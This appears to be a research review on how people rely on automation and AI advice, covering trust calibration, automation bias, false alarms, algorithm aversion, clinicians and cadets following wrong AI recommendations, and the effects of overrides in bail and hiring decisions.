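In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. "Use" means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing automation. "Abuse" happens when designers automate a task, and managers introduce the result, without properly considering how it will affect human performance.

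*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Disuse includes both low adoption, where people never adopt a system, and under-reliance, where they consult it but ignore correct advice.

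Abuse is the term most relevant to mandatory use. It tends to leave people with whatever work the machine cannot do, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that it can lead to both misuse and disuse. A manager can mandate a system without abuse by testing it carefully and giving staff time to check its advice before requiring them to use it. An optional system can also be badly designed, but staff can protect themselves by switching it off, and a mandate removes that protection.

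### Trust compared with self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied when people hand a task to a machine. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could operate it by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers, some of which developed faults. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four of these experiments. In the first, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. The second showed that trust alone did not determine what people did. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when it did not. If *T* is trust and *C* is self-confidence, both rated out of ten, the likelihood of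 using the automation rises with

*T* − *C*.

An operator who rates their trust in the controller at 7 would probably use it if they rate their self-confidence at 5, but not if they rate it at 9. Either rating can be mistaken. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

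Lee's statistical model accounted for 61–87% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers, and a third experiment with different faults gave similar results. The model also included each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control, so trust and self-confidence alone accounted for less of the variation.

Trust alone is a poor predictor of whether people use automation. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged the published correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used or followed it. The average was 0.15, so trust explained only about 2% of the differences in behaviour. In one of Lee and Moray's experiments, the correlations were slightly negative. These correlations come from comparing different people and don't account for self-confidence, whereas Lee's model was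 based on the same people over time and included their self-confidence. This matters because someone who trusts a machine highly may still not use it if they trust themselves more.

Patton's own experiments support this explanation. People used an automated aid more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Task difficulty had a less consistent effect. It did not affect how much participants used the aid in a simulated warehouse, but when they had to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels.

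### Does trust match what the system can do?

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. "Overtrust" exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse, while "distrust" falls short of it and can lead to disuse.

A person's trust in a system can match its average accuracy but be wrong for each of its functions. Suppose a shop's software is right about coats 95% of the time and about hats 65% of the time, and a buyer trusts it as if it were right 80% of the time about both. The buyer then trusts its advice too much on hats and too little on coats. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely trust follows such differences between a system's functions, or changes in its performance over time.

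Even well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions. Patton describes a pattern called probability matching, in which people follow a system about as often as it is right. If they follow an 80% accurate system in 80% of cases but choose those cases at random, their accuracy on a yes-or-no decision is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

Users would have been right 80% of the time if they had always followed the system's advice. To do better, they would need to know which advice is likely to be wrong, and they cannot work that out from the system's overall accuracy.

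Trust is also hard to calibrate because it affects what people learn about a system. Lee and See describe how people don't use a system they distrust, so they get little information about it and their trust is unlikely to grow. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with one using the system all the time and the other never using it. First impressions also last, so a system that starts out unreliable and improves tends to earn less trust than one that starts out reliable and gets worse.

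This loop should be weaker for many decision-support systems than for machines that act. An operator has to hand a pump over to an automatic controller to see how well the controller works, but a buyer who looks at a sales forecast and ignores it can still compare it with actual sales later.

### Missing what the system misses, and following it when it is wrong

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it.

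In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, respond when any of several gauges entered a danger zone, and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

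The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of the experiment's 100 events, no instructions for six, and wrong instructions for the other six.

| What the aid did | Average successes with the aid | Average successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

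(The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting the other results from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

The aided group nevertheless did better overall. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the high error rates but not this result. The aid added about 11 successes on the events it got right and removed about six on the events it got wrong or missed. If the success rates in the table stayed the same, the aid would stop improving the total once it failed on about 20% of events. But people might check a less reliable aid more often, and one missed engine fire can matter more than many correct button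 presses.

Self-reported overtrust does not explain these errors well. Students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that it gave correct notification 81% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right.

Students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. This fits one of Skitka's explanations, that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. But the students answered these questions after the experiment, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than what caused it. Skitka also suggests that people prefer to save mental effort and may treat a computer as an authority.

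Professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Telling people to check automated advice may not help much. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every instruction and displayed the word "Verify" next to the instructions for half of them. Some also worked in pairs. None of these measures detectably reduced omission or commission errors. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. An employer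 that makes a system compulsory therefore cannot assume that ordering people to check its output will prevent over-reliance.

### Complacency when people are busy

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people doing several tasks often missed the failures of a highly reliable system. In a 1989 experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all failures. Later experiments repeated the 1993 result with experienced pilots and with rarer failures, so inexperience and an unrealistic number of faults do not fully explain it.

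In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on attention. A busy person who does not look at the gauges will miss a fault if the system gives no warning, and will have no reason to doubt a wrong instruction. Inattention explains omission errors well. But commission errors can also happen when people see contradictory information and give it too little weight, so paying more attention to the gauges would not prevent all of these errors.

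Checking a system infrequently can be reasonable. For example, if a system fails once in 1,000 cases and each undetected failure costs £500, checking one case saves 50 pence on average. That is not worthwhile if the check takes £1 of someone's time. Lee and See cite Moray's 2003 argument that people may be balancing these costs sensibly. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher therefore needs to know how often that person should have checked, not just that they missed a failure.

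People's general attitudes don't reliably predict who will miss failures. In another 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

Doing some of the work themselves can help people notice when automation fails. In a 1996 flight simulation, participants who monitored an engine themselves for ten minutes were then much better at detecting failures of the automated monitor than those who had left it on throughout. People can get this practice whenever they like only if they are allowed to switch the system off.

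### Why false alarms make people ignore real ones

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argue that designers often set alarms without considering how often the problem occurs (the base rate).

When a problem is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is quite accurate. Suppose software checks a machine 10,000 times, and the machine has a fault on ten of those occasions. The software detects nine of the ten faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 9,990 checks, which is about 200 times. Only nine of its 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of faults it detects and *f* the share of fault-free checks that trigger an alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

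*bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more faults. Patton reports that false alarms make people respond more slowly to later alarms, or not at all. When a system often misses problems, people instead stop assuming that no alarm means no problem, and they check the underlying information more often. The extra checking takes time but protects against omission errors.

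People can respond to an alarm's reputation as well as to their own experience of it. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the delay. A manager who reassured staff about an alarm could therefore get them to respond faster without improving it, though the staff would then spend more time on false alarms.

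### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Logg and colleagues call laypeople's preference for algorithmic advice "algorithm appreciation." Their 2019 findings seem to contradict the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion.

In the first of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone was told 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' guesses, and others that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

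weight on advice = (first guess − final guess) / (first guess − advice).

The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. On average, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would have moved to 174 in the first case and 177 in the second.

Three differences between the experiments help explain why they disagree.

| | Algorithm aversion (2015) | Algorithm appreciation (2019) |
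|---|---|---|
| Had people seen the algorithm make errors? | The aversion appeared among those who had | No, in the weight experiment |
| What was the rival to the algorithm? | Usually the person's own judgement | Mainly advice from other people |
| Who took part? | Mostly people without relevant expertise | Mostly laypeople, plus national-security professionals in one experiment |

Seeing errors can put people off automated advice, partly because they may expect a machine to be perfect. Lee and See cite research from 2002 in which people who expected perfection stopped using a system after finding that it made mistakes. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

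What an algorithm is compared with matters because people tend to give too little weight to any advice, whoever it comes from. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging it with one's own estimate (a weight of 0.5) is generally most accurate, but people usually give it a weight of only 0.30–0.35. An experiment that compares a person's own judgement with an algorithm's therefore cannot show whether they distrust the algorithm or are too attached to their own opinion. People can also appreciate algorithms and still under-rely on them. Participants gave nearly perfect advice a weight of 0.45, which was too low, although they could not know how good the advice was.

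The effect of errors also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Experts may rely on automated advice more or less than non-experts do. The national-security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate. But in a 1996 comparison cited by Lee and See, pilots relied on automation more than students did. The pilots were used to working with automation, while the professional forecasters were used to relying on their own judgement. Reliance may therefore fall with experience of a task and rise with experience of a reliable system. Comparing the pilots with the forecasters cannot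 prove this, because they did different tasks.

### When use is free and when it is forced

Studies of these mechanisms differ in how much choice they give people. Lee and Moray's participants decided whether to switch a controller on. Skitka's students could ignore the aid but could not turn it off, much like staff who must consult a system but may override it. Patton finds that results differ between the two kinds of study. When automation is always present, its accuracy, the difficulty of the task, trust and earlier experience affect how much people depend on it. When people choose whether to use it, a smaller set of studies suggests that their decision depends mainly on trust and self-confidence.

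These studies used different tasks and systems, so they cannot show that freedom caused the difference. None of the experiments described above randomly assigned people to free or compulsory use of the same system. The table's predictions for compulsory use are therefore untested, though some have indirect support.

| Mechanism | Prediction when use is free | Prediction when people must consult the system | Status of the second prediction |
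|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and self-confidence | People use the system when they trust it more than themselves | Confident people consult it but override it more | Untested |
| Distrust that feeds on itself | Doubters stay away and don't notice if the system improves | Doubters see its results, so their trust becomes more accurate | Untested |
| Complacency and automation bias | People check less as they come to depend on the system, but can return to manual work | People check less and lose practice, especially if they are busy | Indirect support: people with an aid they could not switch off checked too little |
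| False alarms | People switch the alarm off | The alarm stays on, but people respond late or not at all | Indirect support: slower responses after false alarms, but no comparison with free use |
| Seeing errors | People return to their own judgement | People stay with the system but override more, including when it is right | Untested |

If an employer requires people to follow the advice as well as consult it, and enforces that rule, neither trust nor self-confidence can change the decision. Patton cites a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, which proposes that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide. Staff also have less reason to look for mistakes they can't act on, though they might still check if they could report errors to someone who can correct them.

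Compulsory consultation could therefore show sceptics that a good system works, but it could also make people who already depend on the system less likely to check its advice. Requiring everyone to try the system for a limited period would give sceptics that evidence, and regular periods of unaided work could keep everyone in practice. The ten-minute result from the flight simulator gives some support to regular unaided work, but the benefit of a trial period for trust remains a guess.

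## How often do people now follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

In three studies that recorded people's answers before and after they saw AI advice, participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 15–35% of cases and kept a wrong answer despite right advice in 36–90%. The rates varied widely because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and advice. Other recent studies measure reliance differently, so their figures can't be compared with these.

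### Measuring changes of mind

Researchers who record people's answers before and after advice can calculate two measures introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

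Suppose two physicians each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Each is right 70 times before seeing the advice, and the advice is right 80 times.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Physician A switches | Physician B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

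Physician A has a relative AI reliance of 12/20, or 60%, and a relative self-reliance of 7/10, or 70%. Physician B scores 75% and 100%. A ends with 79 right decisions and B with 85.

Neither raw agreement nor the number of switches shows this difference, because both are the same for the two physicians. Each physician's final decisions match the advice in 85 cases. In 70 of those, the physician had already given the same answer before seeing the advice, and in the other 15 the physician switched to it. Counting how often A ends up agreeing with wrong advice is also misleading. A does so in 13 of 20 cases, but had already made the same mistake in ten of them.

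Many studies still report these simpler counts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report how often people agreed with the advice and eight how often they switched. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports a result that depended on the measure. People who saw the advice from the start seemed to agree with right advice more often than people who decided first. But when the advice was right, 89% of participants' first decisions already matched it, and the result reversed after the researchers accounted for those matches.

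Neither relative measure means much alone, because someone who never changes an answer has perfect relative self-reliance but zero relative AI reliance, and someone who always follows the advice has the opposite. It helps to check whether people switch more often when the advice would correct them than when it would mislead them. Physician A switches in 60% of the first kind of case and 30% of the second.

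### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

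Kahn and colleagues analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of these rounds and cadets in 3.9%. The reported rates of algorithm aversion, defined as not following right advice, were 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for cadets. The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice.

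These percentages are hard to interpret because their denominators, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for cadets, match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. About half the advice was wrong, so someone who followed all of it would have a rate of only about 50%. If nine-tenths of the advice had been right, the same behaviour would have given a rate of 10%. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on just the rounds with wrong advice. It predicts that the public followed wrong advice in 18.2% of those rounds and cadets in 8.3%, roughly double the headline figures.

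The aversion rates have a more serious problem. Doubling them in the same way implies that people "rejected" right advice about 90% of the time. The researchers probably counted everyone who did not switch, including people whose first answer was already right. If so, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly would count as averse in every round with right advice. The paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a yes-or-no answer only half the time, and the totals are about twice as large as that would allow. The figures therefore cannot show that rejecting right advice was the more common error.

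The similar rates of not switching also don't show that the two groups were equally averse to advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got only 52%, barely better than guessing. Cadets therefore probably had fewer wrong answers to correct, so they could have been more willing than the public to accept corrections and still have switched about as often.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more reliable. They probably began with more right answers than the public did, yet wrong advice led them to change fewer of those answers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but in their model people with a stronger background in AI did not make fewer of these errors. Timing may also have contributed, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much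 more familiar.

Cadets paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not improve anyone's answers.

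### Art, skin lesions and a failing chess adviser

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies to find out how well people perform when advice is wrong. In two of these studies, participants made 24 judgements each and received wrong advice on five. One tested non-experts on art. The other, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), asked dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions.

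| | Art (244 non-experts) | Skin lesions (223 dermatologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Right answers before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right answers after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |

The dermatologists rarely gave up a right answer because of wrong advice, but they also kept nine out of ten wrong answers that the advice would have corrected. With advice, the non-experts changed more answers from wrong to right, but also more from right to wrong.

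Neither group seems to have been good at telling right advice from wrong. The non-experts switched in 33% of cases where they were right and the advice was wrong, and in 31% of cases where they were wrong and the advice was right. The dermatologists switched in 15% and 10%, respectively. These are averages of each participant's own rates. The five cases with wrong advice may also have been unusually hard, since participants got only about half of them right unaided, so people may have been less sure of their right answers there than of their wrong answers elsewhere.

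Some people may also resist wrong advice because they are reluctant to follow advice in general. Non-experts who gave more right final answers on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases with right advice (correlation −0.42). This suggests that many of them rejected advice without judging each case on its merits.

Liu also reanalysed a chess experiment in which, for one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. Good moves made up 70% of that group's final choices in the ten rounds before the change, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing the advice did not get detectably worse. They seem to have kept following an adviser they had learned to rely on, and had only partly adjusted ten rounds later.

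### Physicians and nurses given faulty advice

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used people without relevant expertise. Recent studies of language models have tested more professionals, but still on written cases rather than real patients.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. After each answer, the physician saw a language model's answer with extracts from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each extract supported the model's answer, and could then revise their own answer.

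With the model's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they accepted it in 110 of 171 cases (relative AI reliance, 64.3%). When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (relative self-reliance, 64.6%). They could therefore tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they switched in 64% of the first group of cases and 35% of the second. But the counts imply that the model was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by copying every answer.

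The physicians changed 23 right answers, 17 of them in cases with wrong advice. In the other six, they apparently changed a right answer even though the model agreed with it. Relative self-reliance leaves out such errors, so it doesn't measure all the harm that can occur during a consultation.

Physicians kept a right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the extracts for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one extract supported it. They were also more likely to accept right advice when it seemed well supported (77%, compared with 34%). Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the quality of the extracts, and physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer. Some may have judged an extract supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

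Relative AI reliance was 64% in this study but 10% in the skin-lesion study, although both tested physicians in dermatology. Reading and rating the sources may have made physicians more open to correction, or physicians may be more willing to defer on a written question about treatment than on a diagnosis from an image. The studies differ in too many ways to tell.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

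Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The group offered flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%). These gaps probably understate the harm of reading a wrong recommendation, since half of that group's cases had no planted error. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have unaided.

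*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians. Showing accuracy ratings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, so it may be possible to reduce the harm from planted errors.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of the West Point pattern. Its 68 participants, mostly nurses, rejected only 16% of right recommendations but accepted 50% of wrong ones, even though they trusted the wrong ones less.

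Much of the difference from West Point may come from how the researchers counted acceptance. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted or rejected each recommendation without first giving their own answer, so a nurse who already agreed with a right recommendation would count as accepting it. At West Point, a cadet who already agreed apparently counted as rejecting the recommendation, because the cadet did not change answers. Choudhury and colleagues also recorded 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rates could be slightly higher.

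### Giving up on "I don't know"

Most of these studies require participants to answer, but in practice people can sometimes decline. A physician might instead ask a colleague or order another test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know.

In five experiments with 3,132 participants, people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always leave a question blank or say they did not know. The researchers chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong. In the last two experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer.

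| How people got the advice | Money at stake? | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Right answers: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could ask for it | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| They could ask for it | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| It appeared automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| It appeared automatically | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In an earlier experiment in the series, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among those who could consult it.

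Having money at stake made people only slightly more careful. In the group who saw advice automatically and had money at stake, 14% of answers were right, 7% were "I don't know" and 79% were wrong. That is an average loss of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than one cent for people without AI.

Participants did not know that Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions to defeat the AI. Someone whose past experience with AI was good could reasonably have expected it to know the colour of a uniform, so following such poor advice could have been sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it cannot be. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an adviser that fails unexpectedly. It is unknown whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right, in which case fewer of them might be an improvement.

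### Why the rates differ

The first three rows of this table are directly comparable because they cover only cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The other rows use different counts.

| Study | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Share of advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, Liu | 33% | 69% | 79% |
| Skin lesions, Liu | 15% | 90% | 79% |
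| Written dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 35% | 36% | About 88% |
| Primary-care cases, Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | 16% | 48% |
| Aircraft, Kahn and colleagues | 18% (public), 8% (cadets) | Cannot be calculated | About 50% |

Expertise seems to partly protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%. Both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right.

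Experts may also gain less from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Specialists have fewer errors to correct, and the skin-lesion results suggest they may be less willing to accept a correction.

Higher stakes could raise or lower these rates. In the film experiments, money led people to ask for AI advice less often and to get more answers right when they had the advice. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer is worth the effort of checking. For example, people might check an email to their boss more carefully than a label for a tweet's mood. None of the clinical studies put a patient at risk. Physicians might check more carefully with a real patient,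 but a full waiting room would leave them less time to do it.

When an adviser is nearly always right, people have little reason to check its advice, as the complacency experiments showed, so they may miss a larger share of its errors. But there are also fewer errors to miss. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the right answer received wrong advice in only 48 of 736 decisions. They gave up the right answer in 35% of those cases, or about 2% of all decisions.

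The effect of wrong advice also depends on how persuasive it is. In one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, 258 people planned trips with an AI's help, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with 17 points in the art study.

Most of these experiments show the advice to everyone, so they reveal little about people who choose to seek it. Wrong advice might do these people less harm than the averages suggest if they mainly ask when they are unsure, because fewer of their own answers would have been right. It might do more harm if the people who ask most often are those who trust the system most.

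The few studies that let people choose whether to get advice do not settle this. Liu cites 2025 research by Nair and colleagues in which people who asked for AI assistance were less susceptible to misleading advice than people who received it unasked. But in the film experiments, "I don't know" answers fell about as much when people had to request the advice as when it appeared automatically. Those participants rarely went without advice, requesting it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and on 4.5 when a wrong answer cost them money.

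## Do overrides make decisions better or worse?

Overrides made decisions worse on average in field studies of bail judges, hiring managers and merchants at a car-parts retailer. They helped in some other settings, mainly where staff had information that the system lacked. Even when overrides make a system's users less accurate, the freedom to override can improve decisions overall if it leads many more people to use a good system.

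### The condition for a useful override

Overriding improves accuracy if the person is right more often than the system in the cases they override. The system's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine this, because a tool that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong in most of the few cases that a well-informed user overrides.

In a yes-or-no decision, the person who overrides is right whenever the system is wrong, so more than half of the overridden recommendations must be wrong. This assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If they don't, let *q* be the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong, *G* the loss that a corrective override avoids, and *L* the loss that a detrimental override causes. Overriding pays if

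*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

Suppose missing a child in danger is nine times as harmful as a needless investigation. Staff who order investigations against a tool's advice then do more good than harm if more than one in ten of those investigations proves necessary. For numerical forecasts, the usual test is whether people's adjustments reduce the system's average error.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

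To apply this condition, researchers need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the advice. Often nobody finds out.

| Override | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| A judge detains a defendant whom the tool would release | Whether the defendant would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble |
| A manager hires a low-scoring applicant ahead of a high-scoring one | How well the high-scoring applicant would have done |
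| A hotline worker closes a case that the tool marks as high-risk | What an investigation would have found |
| A merchant drops a product that the tool would keep in stock | How many the shop would have sold |

In bail decisions, courts learn how released defendants behave but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released. A count of known outcomes would therefore include the mistakes in lenient overrides but miss those in harsh ones.

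Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. By law, judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers had a clear standard for assessing the judges' decisions.

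A judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical court that released the same share of defendants but chose those with the lowest risk scores. To do this, they had to estimate how often those defendants, including the ones judges had detained, would have committed misconduct if released.

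The court's rota made this possible, because it assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given shift. Different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain risk score see misconduct among 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%. Extending that trend gives an estimate of 14% if judges released all of them. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

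### Judges, managers and merchants who did worse than the system

At the same release rate, the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

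The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the judges' performance probably doesn't reflect a greater concern about one kind of misconduct. But the comparison keeps each judge's release rate fixed, and banning overrides could change that rate, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen under a ban.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar problem at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. The test contained useful information, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. This matters to firms where half of new workers leave within about three months.

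The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. On average, the 445 managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

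Some applicants whom managers had passed over later got a job at the same firm, which partly filled in the missing outcomes. Among them, green applicants stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

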